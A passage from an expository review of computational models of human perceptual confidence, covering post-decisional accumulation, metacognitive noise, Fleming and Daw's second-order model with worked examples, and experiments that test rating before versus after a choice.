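Unlike a change of mind, a confidence rating is graded. Pleskac and Busemeyer used one diffusion process to explain choice, response time and confidence in *A Dynamic and Stochastic Theory of Choice, Response Time, and Confidence* (2007), and published the full model, two-stage dynamic signal detection, in 2010. The first stage is ordinary drift diffusion with drift rate δ, noise s, bound θ and a starting point z, which can favour one answer. In the second stage, the evidence total continues to drift for a time τ after the choice. The viewer then compares the total with a set of confidence thresholds, which can differ between "left" and "right" choices, and reports the category it falls in.

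If z is zero, the final evidence in favour of her choice follows a normal curve with variance s²τ. Its mean depends on whether she was right:

after a correct choice: θ + δτ
after an error: θ − δτ

After she decides, the drift keeps pulling the total towards the correct side, so extra time raises her confidence in a right answer and lowers it in a wrong one. The table shows a cautious and a hasty viewer, both with δ = 1, s = 1 and one second of further accumulation.

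| Bound θ | Average time to decide | Choices correct | Errors with final total against the choice | Correct choices with final total against the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 s | 88% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 s | 73% | 69% | 7% |

The hasty viewer makes over twice as many errors but notices a larger share of them. The gap between the two means is 2δτ, which doesn't depend on θ, so hurrying the choice makes it less accurate without making the ratings any worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The hasty viewer therefore looks like the better judge of herself relative to her performance, and an experimenter who compared the two viewers' meta-d'/d' ratios could easily mistake a difference in timing for a difference in insight.

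People are usually less confident in slow decisions. Continued accumulation after the choice doesn't explain this by itself, because with a fixed drift rate the later evidence would be the same on average however long the choice had taken. Calder-Travis and colleagues explain that Pleskac and Busemeyer dealt with this by letting the drift rate δ vary from trial to trial, even for identical displays, because the brain does not process each one equally well. With δ = 2, a viewer with a bound of 1 decides in about 0.48 seconds on average, and after a correct choice and one further second her total evidence averages 3. With δ = 0.5, she takes 0.92 seconds and her total averages 1.5, so faster decisions go with higher confidence.

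The model predicted a weaker relationship between response time and confidence than the one in Pleskac and Busemeyer's own data. It also has trouble when people give their choice and confidence in a single response, as in one of Aitchison and colleagues' experiments, because there is no second stage to make the ratings vary. One can assume that people choose silently and keep accumulating evidence before they respond, but this makes the model harder to refute.

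*Post choice information integration* (2015) tests the second stage more directly, with three experiments that varied whether participants could still see the stimulus after they had chosen. This affected how well their confidence ratings separated correct choices from errors, which is causal evidence that people use information that arrives between choice and rating. The paper also treats the time between the two responses as something a theory of confidence has to predict. Hellmann (2023) keeps the second stage and adds a parallel estimate of how reliable the stimulus is on each trial. That estimate adds information about the display to the rating, but still no judgement about the decider.

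### A copy that loses information

All of this makes X_conf better than X_act, but ratios below 1 require X_conf to be worse. The simplest way to get them is to add metacognitive noise, which is random disturbance that affects the rating but not the choice. *How Do Humans Give Confidence?* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2023) describes 14 models of confidence in a common notation, and several differ mainly in how the evidence degrades before it reaches the rating.

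In the Gaussian version, X_conf equals X_act plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ_meta. We cannot tell from the data whether this noise arises because the viewer misremembers the evidence or because her thresholds vary. The noise can also push X_conf across the criterion, as if she had evidence against her choice. Shekhar and Rahnev give such trials the lowest confidence rating.

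In the lognormal version, the noise is in the thresholds and grows with their distance from the criterion. If σ_meta is 0.5, the standard deviation of each threshold is about 53% of its average distance, so the boundary for "very sure" varies more than the boundary for "fairly sure". No threshold crosses the criterion. Shekhar and Rahnev prefer this interpretation because people plausibly struggle to keep their standards constant, whereas noise in the evidence would need an unexplained source.

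The decay model assumes that only a proportion p of the evidence survives until the rating, and that Gaussian noise is then added to what is left. Decay alone doesn't make ratings less informative, because if every value of x shrinks by half, the viewer can halve her thresholds and give exactly the same ratings. Ratings become less informative because noise of the same size has a larger effect on a weaker signal. Keeping half the signal with σ_meta = 1 has the same effect as keeping all of it with σ_meta = 2. At one level of difficulty, therefore, only the ratio of noise to surviving signal can be estimated from ratings, which may be one reason why Shekhar and Rahnev could not reliably recover all of the decay model's parameters from simulated data.

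The d' = 2 example shows the effects on the ratio most clearly. The viewer's choices are the same in every row, and she gives a high rating when the evidence for her choice exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1 except in the decay row, where she has halved it to match the shrunken signal, and in the lognormal row, where 1 is the median threshold.

| What reaches the rating | Correct choices rated high | Errors rated high | meta-d'/d' |
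|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 59% | 14% | 1 |
| Copy with Gaussian noise, σ_meta = 1 | 58% | 33% | 0.53 |
| Half the signal, with the same Gaussian noise | 55% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Exact copy, lognormal thresholds with σ_meta = 0.5 | 55% | 18% | 0.82 |

In every case, the noise makes strong and weak evidence harder to tell apart. Errors mostly occur when the evidence is weak, so random increases affect their ratings the most. The share of errors rated with high confidence rises, while the share of correct choices rated that way changes little. The fitted meta-d' therefore falls below d'.

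### Dividing by an uncertain reliability

CASANDRE, which stands for "confidence as a noisy decision reliability estimate", is a model that Boundy-Singer and colleagues published in 2023. It explains the loss by the viewer's imperfect knowledge of her own noise. A given distance from the criterion means more when the evidence is reliable, so she divides by her estimate of how noisy it is:

X_conf = |X_act − c| / σ̂

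σ̂ is her estimate of σ, and it varies from trial to trial with a lognormal distribution. The spread of this distribution, called meta-uncertainty, is the model's key parameter. Suppose x lies 0.8 above the criterion and σ is 1. If σ̂ is 0.5, X_conf is 1.6 and she feels very sure. If σ̂ is 2, X_conf is 0.4 and she feels she is almost guessing, though the evidence and her choice are the same.

CASANDRE's fluctuating estimate of reliability works like the lognormal model's fluctuating threshold, because saying "sure" when |x|/σ̂ exceeds 1 is the same as saying it when |x| exceeds σ̂. With one level of difficulty, a lognormal σ̂ with the same spread as the thresholds in the bottom row of the table also lowers the ratio to about 0.82. The models differ when difficulty varies. As the evidence gets noisier, CASANDRE's viewer scales her thresholds along x, at least roughly, while the lognormal viewer's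 thresholds stay the same on average.

CASANDRE's reliability estimate is self-evaluation only in the limited sense that σ describes the viewer's own nervous system. She uses σ̂ only to rescale the evidence that she already used for the choice. She never considers what that evidence might have been, and because X_conf cannot be negative, she never concludes that she chose wrongly.

### Separating noise from extra information

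A viewer can have noisy ratings and late evidence at the same time. If we add Gaussian noise with σ_meta of about 1.7 to the sum of the two-sample viewer, whose ratio was 1.8, her ratio drops to about 1.07, which few experiments could distinguish from a pure readout. We can't tell from the ratio alone that two large effects have nearly cancelled.

In *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Mamassian and de Gardelle built a model that separates the effects of additional evidence and noise on confidence. They divide the evidence behind a rating into primary evidence, which is a copy of the evidence that drove the choice, and secondary evidence, which is everything else, such as later information or parallel processing of the same display. Confidence boost is the fraction of the total that comes from secondary evidence. Confidence noise then disturbs the mixture.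 A higher boost moves the viewer's confidence judgments towards what they call a superideal level, better than anyone could reach with the choice evidence alone, while noise makes the judgments worse. If the mixture contradicts the choice, the evidence takes a negative sign, so the model allows for error detection.

At a single stimulus strength, many combinations of noise and boost produce the same ratings, but with several strengths researchers can estimate both parameters. This is probably because confidence noise stays the same size across strengths while information about the stimulus grows with strength, so the two affect ratings differently on easy and hard trials.

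Mamassian and de Gardelle's preferred experiment also avoids rating scales. Participants make two perceptual decisions in a row and then say which one they feel more confident about. They don't have to keep a scale steady across hundreds of trials, but they do have to remember how sure they were of the first decision. Mamassian and de Gardelle also define confidence slightly differently, as the estimated probability that one would make the same decision again with the same stimulus. Under this definition, someone who is consistently fooled by a visual illusion can be confident and wrong without being overconfident. When there is no such bias, the definition agrees with the one that treats confidence as the estimated probability of being correct.

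A high boost raises the question of why people didn't use the extra information to choose. Calder-Travis and colleagues object to models with separate accumulators for choice and confidence because a brain built this way would use twice the energy on the same evidence, and it could improve its choices by averaging the two totals. The objection is much weaker against models that use late evidence, because people had to choose before that evidence arrived. It does count against models in which a better copy of the evidence is available at the moment of choice but goes unused.

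### When the key press adds nothing

The second stage of the two-sample model can contradict the first, but Fleming and Daw show that this alone does not justify calling it a judge of the first. When the viewer gives her rating, she has X_conf and also knows which key she pressed. We can use probability theory to work out whether knowing the key press should change her view of the dots.

Suppose her total is −1.0 and she pressed "right", which shows that X_act, the first sample, was positive. Given a total of −1.0, the first sample has an expected value of half the total, −0.5, and a variance of σ²/2, whether the dots drifted right or left. The probability that she would have pressed "right" is therefore 0.24 in both cases, so the key press is no evidence for either direction, and her confidence is 0.12 with or without it.

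In statistical language, X_conf is sufficient for X_act, meaning that the total already contains everything X_act could reveal about the direction. This is true of any perfect accumulator, one that adds up evidence and loses none of it. The viewer needs the key press only to know whether the rating should refer to "right" or "left". Her beliefs about the dots would be the same if a computer had pressed the key at random. Fleming and Daw therefore treat the post-decisional model as an intermediate case, because the rating draws on more evidence than the choice but uses the same calculation as the readout.

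Forgetting changes this. Suppose only a fraction λ of the first sample survives until the rating, so that X_conf = λX_act + X_new. Given X_conf, the expected value of X_act is now

(λX_conf + (1 − λ)d) / (1 + λ²)

where d is +1 for rightward drift and −1 for leftward. With λ = 1 the term containing d vanishes, which is the case above. With any λ below 1 it remains, so a positive X_act, and with it a press of "right", is likelier when the dots really went right. A viewer who ignores her own key press is then throwing away evidence. The table follows the same trial, with samples of +0.4 and −1.4, for three degrees of forgetting, on the assumption that she knows λ and σ.

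| Share of the first sample kept | X_conf | Confidence in "right", ignoring the key press | Confidence in "right", using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Half | −1.2 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| None | −1.4 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

In the bottom row she has no memory of what she saw before choosing. Her only remaining clue to it is that she pressed "right", which is informative because she is correct 84% of the time. Fleming and Daw suggest that this may explain a result from Jazayeri and Movshon, whose participants made a two-way judgement about moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the answer they had already given. This apparent bias may be a sensible response to fading evidence.

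The same argument applies to a noisy copy. Suppose that after the viewer presses "right", Gaussian noise with σ_meta = 1 leaves her with an X_conf of exactly 0. The copy favours neither direction, but her key press shows that the original was positive, so her confidence should be 0.76. If the copy is −0.5, which favours "left", her confidence should still be 0.73. In this model it can never fall below 0.5, however negative the copy, because the original favoured "right" and the copy contains no additional information about the dots. Shekhar and Rahnev give the lowest rating to trials where the copy contradicts the choice, which respects this minimum but ignores how much information the key press provides. To use that information, the viewer has to treat her own choice as a clue to evidence that she can no longer inspect. Fleming and Daw's second-order model extends this step to any two variables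 that are correlated but distinct.

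## Confidence as an inference about one's own decision

When the viewer's memory of the dots has faded, the key she pressed is a clue to evidence she can no longer inspect. This is the general case in Fleming and Daw's second-order model, because X_act and X_conf are always separate variables. They introduce the calculation with two people, which is easier to follow because nobody expects to see directly what drove another person's choice.

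### Rating another person's choice

Suppose the viewer's colleague Tom watches the same dots. He sees which key she presses and says how likely she is to be right. Her choice depends on her impression of the dots, X_act. Tom can't see that impression, so he judges from her choice and his own impression, X_conf.

Let d be the true direction, with +1 for right and −1 for left. Each impression is d plus Gaussian noise:

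X_act = d + noise with standard deviation σ_act
X_conf = d + noise with standard deviation σ_conf
correlation between the two noises = ρ

In matrix form, the pair follows a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution in which both means are d and the covariance matrix is

Σ = [ σ_act², ρσ_actσ_conf ; ρσ_actσ_conf, σ_conf² ]

The first parameter, σ_act, determines how good she is at the task. With σ_act = 1 she is right 84% of the time. The second, σ_conf, determines how accurate Tom's impression is. The coupling ρ measures how much of the error in their impressions is shared. If the randomly jittering dots happen to drift left for a moment, both impressions shift left, but noise in her visual system affects only hers.

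Here ρ is the correlation between the two impressions when the direction stays the same. Across leftward and rightward trials together, the correlation is higher because both impressions depend on the direction of the dots. When both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.5, the correlation over all trials is 0.75.

Tom has his impression and her key press, a. By Bayes' rule he should combine them like this:

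P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is the probability Tom would give direction d if he hadn't seen her key press. For rightward drift it is 1/(1 + exp(−2X_conf/σ_conf²)). The second factor is the probability that she would press that key if the dots moved in direction d, given what Tom saw. The sign ∝ means that he calculates the product for both directions and divides each by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1.

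To calculate the second factor, Tom has to estimate X_act. In the derivation that Fleming and Daw give, X_act follows a normal curve for any given X_conf and d, with

mean = d + ρ(σ_act/σ_conf)(X_conf − d)
variance = (1 − ρ²)σ_act²

The term X_conf − d is the size of Tom's own mistake if the true direction was d. If his impression was too far left, hers probably was too, and the factor ρ(σ_act/σ_conf) converts his mistake into the best guess at hers. She presses "right" when X_act is above 0, so

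P(right | X_conf, d) = Φ(mean / standard deviation)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. If she pressed "right", Tom's confidence in her is the resulting probability of rightward drift. If she pressed "left", it is one minus that probability.

### A worked example

If σ_act = σ_conf = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the mean of X_act simplifies to half of X_conf plus half of d, and its standard deviation is √0.75, or about 0.866. The table shows the calculation after she pressed "right", both when Tom's impression was neutral and when it favoured "left".

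| Step | X_conf = 0 | X_conf = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rightward drift from X_conf alone | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Expected X_act if the dots went right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected X_act if the dots went left | −0.5 | −1 |
| Chance that she presses "right" if the dots went right | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Chance that she presses "right" if the dots went left | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Product for rightward drift | 0.50 × 0.72 = 0.36 | 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.060 |
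| Product for leftward drift | 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.14 | 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.109 |
| Confidence in her choice | 0.36/0.50 = 0.72 | 0.060/0.169 = 0.35 |

In the first column, Tom saw nothing useful, so all his confidence comes from knowing that she is usually right. His confidence is lower than her 84% success rate because his neutral impression suggests that hers was probably weak too.

In the second column, based on Tom's evidence alone, the probability of rightward drift is 0.12. But she pressed "right", which she was four times as likely to do if the dots went right (0.50) as if they went left (0.12), and this raises the probability to 0.35. Tom still thinks she made a mistake, but he is much less sure than if he ignored her choice.

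### Rating one's own choice

Fleming and Daw propose that people rate their own choices in the same way. The viewer now does what Tom did, and X_conf is a variable in her own head. She knows which key she pressed, but she has no direct access to the X_act that made her press it.

The model does not specify why one person would have two variables. X_act and X_conf might run through parallel pathways in the brain, or X_conf might come from the same neurons at a later moment or be a noisy readout of X_act by another region. Fleming and Daw expect ρ to be higher within one person than between two people. One motivation for separating the variables is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can judge stimuli well above chance but have a poor sense of which judgements were right.

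The inference is useful even when X_conf is no more reliable than X_act. Suppose the viewer in the worked example ignored the evidence from her key press and doubted every choice that X_conf contradicted. She would catch 61% of her errors but also doubt 11% of her correct choices. Correct choices are over five times as common as errors, so half of her doubts would be wrong. This is because when two equally reliable variables disagree, each is right half the time. If she also uses her key press as evidence, she doubts a "right" choice only when X_conf falls below about −0.6. She then catches 34% of her errors and doubts 3% of her correct choices, and two thirds of her doubts are justified.

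The viewer now needs more self-knowledge than a readout requires, because she needs values for σ_act, σ_conf and ρ to apply the formula, and all three describe her own mind.

### The simpler models as special cases

The first-order and post-decisional models correspond to particular values of the same three parameters. If σ_act = σ_conf and ρ = 1, X_act and X_conf are identical, so the variance of X_act given X_conf is zero. The key press then gives her no new information, and the formula reduces to the readout, in which confidence can't fall below 0.5.

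The post-decisional viewer adds a second sample to the first. The sum has a mean of 2d, so we have to halve it to put it on the same scale as X_act. The halved sum has a standard deviation of σ_act/√2, and its noise has a correlation of 1/√2 with the noise in X_act. The factor ρ(σ_act/σ_conf) is then exactly 1, and the expected value of X_act is

d + 1 × (X_conf − d) = X_conf

The direction d no longer appears, so the key press cancels out of Bayes' rule. This is the sufficiency property of a perfect accumulator, and it holds whenever ρ = σ_conf/σ_act.

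In the reverse case, X_conf is X_act plus extra noise, so ρ = σ_act/σ_conf. As before, the key press strongly affects confidence, but confidence can't fall below 0.5.

| Relation between the variables | Parameters | Can she detect errors? | Does her key press inform her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | σ_conf = σ_act, ρ = 1 | No | No |
| X_conf contains X_act and more | σ_conf < σ_act, ρ = σ_conf/σ_act | Yes | No |
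| X_conf is a noisy copy of X_act | σ_conf > σ_act, ρ = σ_act/σ_conf | No | Yes |
| Each contains something the other lacks | ρ smaller than both ratios | Yes | Yes |

So the second-order model differs in practice from the simpler models when each variable carries information the other lacks. Fleming and Daw use the same nesting to reinterpret a debate about whether the brain computes confidence serially, from the same evidence after the decision, or in parallel with the decision. A high ρ with a noisy X_conf would resemble the serial arrangement and a low ρ the parallel one, so one set of equations can describe both.

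The two samples can also be so strongly correlated that pressing a key is evidence against that choice. Suppose σ_act = 1, σ_conf = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, and X_conf is 0 when she presses "right". If the dots had gone right, her precise X_conf should have been near 1, so a large leftward error must have lowered it. The same error would almost certainly have lowered X_act too, probably enough to make her press "left". Her confidence in "right" should therefore be only 0.16.

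### What the models predict

Fleming and Daw compare the models on three patterns: the X-pattern, error detection, and the effect of the key press on confidence.

Simulations of 10,000 trials at each of seven stimulus strengths showed that all the models produce a similar X-pattern in the ratings. In the post-decisional and second-order models, the pattern has a cause that the readout lacks. After an error on a strong stimulus, X_conf usually favours the other answer, so the viewer has grounds to think that she pressed the wrong key.

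Error detection distinguishes the simplest first-order model from the other two. In the second-order model, the rate of error detection depends on σ_conf and ρ. When both standard deviations are 1, the viewer detects 57% of her errors if ρ = 0, 34% if ρ = 0.5, 19% if ρ = 0.8 and none if ρ = 1.

Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice can change confidence in it. With X_conf held at 0, the viewer gives each direction a probability of 0.5 before she presses a key, and gives the chosen direction 0.72 afterwards. The noisier X_conf is, the more weight she should give the key press. If σ_act = σ_conf, the key press is less informative when X_act and X_conf are more strongly correlated, and at ρ = 1 it has no effect on her confidence.

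### Rating before and after choosing

Experimenters can't hold X_conf at 0, but they can ask people to rate their confidence either before or after responding. Before responding, the viewer can at best report the probability of the likelier direction given X_conf. After responding, she can apply the full formula. The table shows her average confidence in both cases for the worked example, separately for correct and incorrect choices.

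| When she rates | Correct choices | Errors | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pressing a key | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| After pressing a key | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Her confidence ratings separate correct choices from errors much better when she gives them after the key press, even though she has seen nothing new. This is because a conflict between X_conf and her choice suggests an error, and before the key press there is no choice to compare with X_conf. In the first-order model, it makes no difference whether she rates her confidence before or after choosing, unless more evidence arrives in between.

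Fleming and Daw also predict that ratings are lower overall after a choice, and their simulations show this across a range of settings. The rise in sensitivity is a better test, because overall confidence should fall only if X_conf is the more reliable of the two variables or if the viewer's beliefs about herself are wrong. If her beliefs are correct, her average rating after choosing equals her actual accuracy, and her average rating before choosing equals the accuracy she would have if she chose by X_conf. Both are 84% when σ_act = σ_conf, as in the table.

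Fleming and Daw acknowledge that people who rate first in such tests may silently choose before they rate, which would make the two conditions the same. The prediction also affects comparisons between existing experiments. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys could take the sure bet only instead of choosing a direction, whereas a person who rates a completed choice can also use her own response as evidence. If the second-order model is right, researchers should be careful about treating sure bets and ratings as equivalent measures of confidence.

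The same logic may apply outside perception. People often value an item more after choosing it and value the rejected one less. Psychologists have traditionally explained this as an attempt to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. Fleming and Daw point out that the shift could also be a sensible inference, because someone with limited access to the reasons for her choice can treat the choice as evidence of what she likes.

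It also matters whether an experimenter asks people how confident they are or what they saw. A person with blindsight may have a hunch that his answer was right without reporting that he saw anything. That hunch could rest partly on the answer itself, so confidence in a response is not always a good measure of how visible the stimulus was.

### Better or worse than performance

A pure readout has a meta-d'/d' ratio of 1. In the second-order model, the ratio can be above or below 1 because X_conf can be a better or worse signal than X_act.

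| Noise in X_conf | Correct choices rated high | Errors rated high | meta-d'/d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_conf = 0.7 | 56% | 1% | 1.7 |
| σ_conf = 1 | 56% | 8% | 1.1 |
| σ_conf = 2 | 56% | 39% | 0.34 |

Her choices are equally good in every row. The middle row shows that the ratio can exceed 1 even when X_conf is only about as good as X_act, as long as their errors partly differ. The bottom row is the noisy copy, since ρ equals σ_act/σ_conf there.

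Fleming and Daw call ratios above 1 hyper-metacognitive sensitivity. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 trials, with ρ fixed at 0.5 and random values for both noise levels, and fitted meta-d' to each as if it came from a person. Ratios above 1 were associated with an X_conf less noisy than X_act and with more error detection. Data from four of their earlier experiments on people also contain many such ratios. Each person in those experiments did only 250 to 500 trials, so some of these ratios must be due to chance, but the model is a reason to expect that some are genuine.

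In an extreme case, X_act could be almost pure noise while X_conf is informative. The viewer would then choose at chance but still have a fair idea of which choices were right. Researchers have reported something like this and call it "blind insight". A readout model can't explain it, because when choices are at chance, the evidence used to make them can't indicate which ones are right.

### Why closer coupling lowers sensitivity here

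In the second-order model, metacognitive sensitivity falls when X_conf gets noisier. It also falls when ρ rises, even if both noise levels stay the same. If Tom shares nearly all of the viewer's random errors, he will usually be wrong when she is and will approve of her mistakes. The same applies when one person both makes the choice and rates it. Fleming and Daw suggest that a loss of insight in some neurological and psychiatric conditions could reflect an abnormally high ρ, although a noisy X_conf or false beliefs about oneself could have the same effect.

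An earlier model with two correlated samples makes the opposite prediction. Jang, Wallsten and Huber (2012) developed it for memory in *A Stochastic Detection and Retrieval Model for the Study of Metacognition*. In their experiment, people studied pairs of unrelated nouns, then saw the first word of each pair again and rated from 0% to 100% how likely they were to recall its partner. They later took a recall test. In the model, a person recalls the partner if one sample of memory strength exceeds a threshold. The other sample determines the rating by where it falls among a set of confidence criteria. Both the threshold and the criteria can vary randomly from trial to trial, and ρ is the correlation between the samples.

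Jang and colleagues used the model to find out why some ratings predict recall better than others. Ratings given after a delay had a correlation of 0.93 with recall, compared with 0.32 for immediate ratings. The best explanation was that the confidence criteria had become less noisy. Ratings were also more accurate when people had already taken a recall test on the same words. In the model, this improvement came from an increase in ρ from 0.35 to 0.68.

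A higher ρ helps in this model because success means that the recall sample exceeded its threshold, and the rating sample is related to success only through ρ. Suppose a person recalls half of the words, the threshold and criteria don't vary, and "high" means a rating sample above its average. With ρ = 0, she gives high ratings to half of the recalled words and half of the forgotten ones. With ρ = 0.35, the shares are 61% and 39%, and with ρ = 0.68, they are 74% and 26%. Fleming and Lau similarly write that if the samples are highly correlated, people tend to be confident when they perform well.

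In the dots task, success means that the key matches the direction of the dots, which is external to the viewer. X_conf carries its own information about that direction, so it would be useful even if ρ were zero. The two models also define ρ differently: for Jang and colleagues it covers everything the two samples have in common, including how well the person learned the word, while for Fleming and Daw it covers only shared noise.

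Part of the disagreement remains even in the dots task, because the two models turn X_conf into a rating differently. Jang and colleagues compare the sample with criteria regardless of whether it agrees with the response, whereas Fleming and Daw's viewer uses her response to interpret the sample. The table shows the difference in average confidence between correct choices and errors under each approach, with both noise levels at 1.

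| ρ | Gap if she uses her key press | Gap if she rates by the strength of X_conf alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Closer coupling helps a viewer who ignores her key press, because the strength of X_conf then better reflects the strength of the evidence she acted on, but it hurts a viewer who uses her key press, because X_conf is then less likely to point against her choice. At ρ = 1, both viewers' confidence is a pure readout. Fleming and Daw suggest that experiments combined with model comparison could decide between the predictions. This would require changing the shared noise without changing the quality of either variable, which looks difficult.

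### Wrong beliefs about one's own noise

So far the viewer has known the true values of σ_act, σ_conf and ρ. Real people have to estimate them and may do so badly. In the following table, the true values are those of the worked example, the viewer has pressed "right", and only her beliefs about the values differ.

| What she believes | Confidence at X_conf = 0 | Confidence at X_conf = −1 |
|---|---|---|
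| The true values | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Her choices rest on better evidence than they do (σ_act = 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Her choices rest on worse evidence than they do (σ_act = 1.5) | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| X_conf is noisier than it is (σ_conf = 2) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| The two variables make unrelated mistakes (ρ = 0) | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The viewer in the second row thinks too highly of her own decisions, so she trusts her key press over evidence that should have made her doubt it. The viewer in the fourth row trusts X_conf too little, with much the same result. Neither could ever detect an error, however strongly X_conf contradicted her, because both beliefs imply that X_conf is just a noisy copy of what drove the choice.

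Fleming and Daw ran a similar simulation with true values of σ_act = 1.5, σ_conf = 1 and ρ = 0.6. They changed one belief about these values at a time and compared confidence with the actual success rate at ten levels of confidence. Small errors in the beliefs produced a range of over- and underconfidence like that found in psychology experiments.

Wrong beliefs mostly affect calibration, not sensitivity. Under every set of beliefs in the table, a higher X_conf gives the viewer more confidence in "right", and a lower X_conf gives her more confidence in "left". At a single level of difficulty, her ratings therefore put the trials in the same order whichever beliefs she holds. She only needs to relabel her ratings, like Carla, who wrote "99%" where "90%" was warranted.

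The same idea appears in work on memory. *A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory* notes that Jang and colleagues' model doesn't explicitly include people's prior beliefs about their own memory, but that people might use these beliefs to set their criteria. Someone who thinks she has a good memory would adopt lenient criteria and often give high ratings. Fleming's 2024 review gives such beliefs a larger role. He argues that confidence depends on people's models of the world and of their own minds, and that inaccuracies in those models explain why metacognitive judgements sometimes diverge from performance.

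### Limits of the model

Fleming and Daw present their model at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level. The model specifies the problem a person faces when she rates her confidence in a choice and the ideal solution given her beliefs, but not the steps by which a brain reaches that solution or the regions that hold the variables. People could behave roughly as the model predicts by following a rule of thumb such as "lower your confidence when something feels inconsistent with your answer", without representing σ_act or ρ.

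The simulations cover only choices between two options. Fleming and Daw think the main idea, inferring the state of the decider from a separate variable, should extend to other decisions, such as choices from memory or between goods, but they don't work this out. The viewer also starts by assuming that both directions are equally likely, and the model doesn't explain how she learns the task or the reliability of her own judgement.

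The model also doesn't describe how a decision unfolds over time. X_act and X_conf are single numbers, so it can't predict how long a choice takes or explain why people are usually less confident in slow ones. It makes the same predictions whether X_conf formed alongside the decision or half a second later, as long as σ_conf and ρ are the same. Fleming and Daw list a version in which both variables evolve over time as a goal for future work.

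None of the models compared allows for slips of the finger. This omission makes the simplest first-order model look weaker than it needs to, because the viewer can notice a slip from X_act alone, without a second variable. Only errors of perception therefore test the model.

The parameters are hard to tell apart using ratings alone. If a viewer's ratings poorly separate her successes from her errors, she may have a noisy X_conf or a tight coupling, and the two can produce similar ratings at a single level of difficulty. An experimenter testing for second-order inference will usually learn more by changing what the viewer knows about her own response than by collecting more ratings.

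## What human and animal experiments show

Most experiments on confidence do not distinguish between the models. Kepecs's rats gave up waiting for a reward after hard decisions, and Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys chose a smaller, certain reward when the neural evidence was weak, but a readout and a separate process of similar quality would both produce that behaviour. The more useful experiments test for a result that at least one model rules out.

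### Noticing one's own errors

Under the simplest readout model, a viewer can never believe she has probably chosen wrongly. However, people can detect their own errors. In experiments that the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt published in 1966, people pressed keys as quickly as they could in response to signals. They corrected many of their mistakes without feedback, and the corrections were faster than their ordinary correct responses. Around 1990, researchers recording electrical activity from the scalp found a related brain signal, the error-related negativity. It is a dip in voltage over the front of the head that starts at about the time of a wrong key press and peaks roughly a tenth of a second later.

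Both findings count against a readout that stops at the key press, but the other models can explain them. In tasks like Rabbitt's the signals are easy to tell apart, so most mistakes probably come from haste. Someone who hits the wrong key in a hurry may already have had the right answer in X_act. She may also get it from evidence that had not yet reached the decision when she responded, like the people in Resulaj and colleagues' experiment who changed direction in mid-movement. The brain signal could come from a conflict between a movement already under way and late evidence for the other key.

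Perceptual errors are more informative, but the proportion that people catch does little to separate the post-decisional model from the second-order model. A viewer who catches 57% of her errors could have a second variable whose noise is unrelated to the noise in X_act, as in the second-order model, or a late sample of evidence slightly weaker than the first, as in the post-decisional model. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to find out whether the viewer learns anything from her own key press.

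### Rating before and after the key press

If people behave like the viewer in the second-order model's worked example, their confidence ratings should separate correct choices from errors much better after the key press than before it, and the difference should be easy to see.

Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, studied confidence using anagrams. Participants worked on a scrambled word, saw a suggested solution, and said whether it was correct. They rated their confidence before seeing the suggestion, after seeing it but before responding, or after responding. Confidence correlated with accuracy in every condition, but more weakly when participants gave the rating before responding.

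The second-order model predicts an effect in this direction, but changing the order of events changed more than whether people had already responded when they rated their confidence. People who rated later had longer to work on the anagram, which could have given them more evidence. Those who rated before seeing the suggestion didn't yet know which word they would have to judge. A post-decisional model could also explain the result.

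Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020), in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, controlled the timing better. Participants saw a cloud of moving red and green dots and judged which colour was in the majority. A cue then showed which key meant "red" and which meant "green" on that trial, so participants could not plan a movement before it appeared. They spoke their confidence rating before the cue, between the cue and the key press, or after the key press. In every condition, a one-second blank followed the dots, which should be long enough for participants to finish processing any delayed evidence.

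A second experiment dropped the cue and kept the same keys throughout, so it compared only ratings made before the press with ratings made after it. In both experiments, Wokke and colleagues measured metacognitive efficiency, which is metacognitive sensitivity minus sensitivity in the colour task. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times more likely the data are if rating after the press improves efficiency than if it makes no difference.

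| Comparison | People | p (one-tailed) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the press or before the cue | 15 | 0.014 | 4.8 |
| After the press or between cue and press | 15 | 0.061 | 1.5 |
| After the press or before it, with fixed keys | 19 | 0.023 | 2.9 |
| Both experiments pooled | | | 19.2 |

The pooled result is reasonably strong, but it comes from small groups and one-sided tests. Metacognitive sensitivity alone did not differ significantly in either experiment. In the second, the statistics imply that people were, if anything, slightly worse at the colour task when they rated their confidence last. Subtracting that lower score from metacognitive sensitivity produces part of the apparent gain in efficiency.

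Fleming and Daw also predicted lower ratings overall after a choice. Average confidence fell slightly in the second experiment, from 2.70 to 2.63, but did not change in the first.

Wokke and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Just before a rating, a frontal electrode and the electrodes over the motor cortex were more closely synchronised in the beta rhythm if the person had already pressed the key. To check whether this was just an after-effect of moving, they had 19 people do the same task but name a random letter instead of rating their confidence. The difference in synchrony disappeared (p = 0.64). The extra synchrony therefore seems to be related to the confidence judgement rather than the movement, although the recordings can't show what information passes between the two areas.

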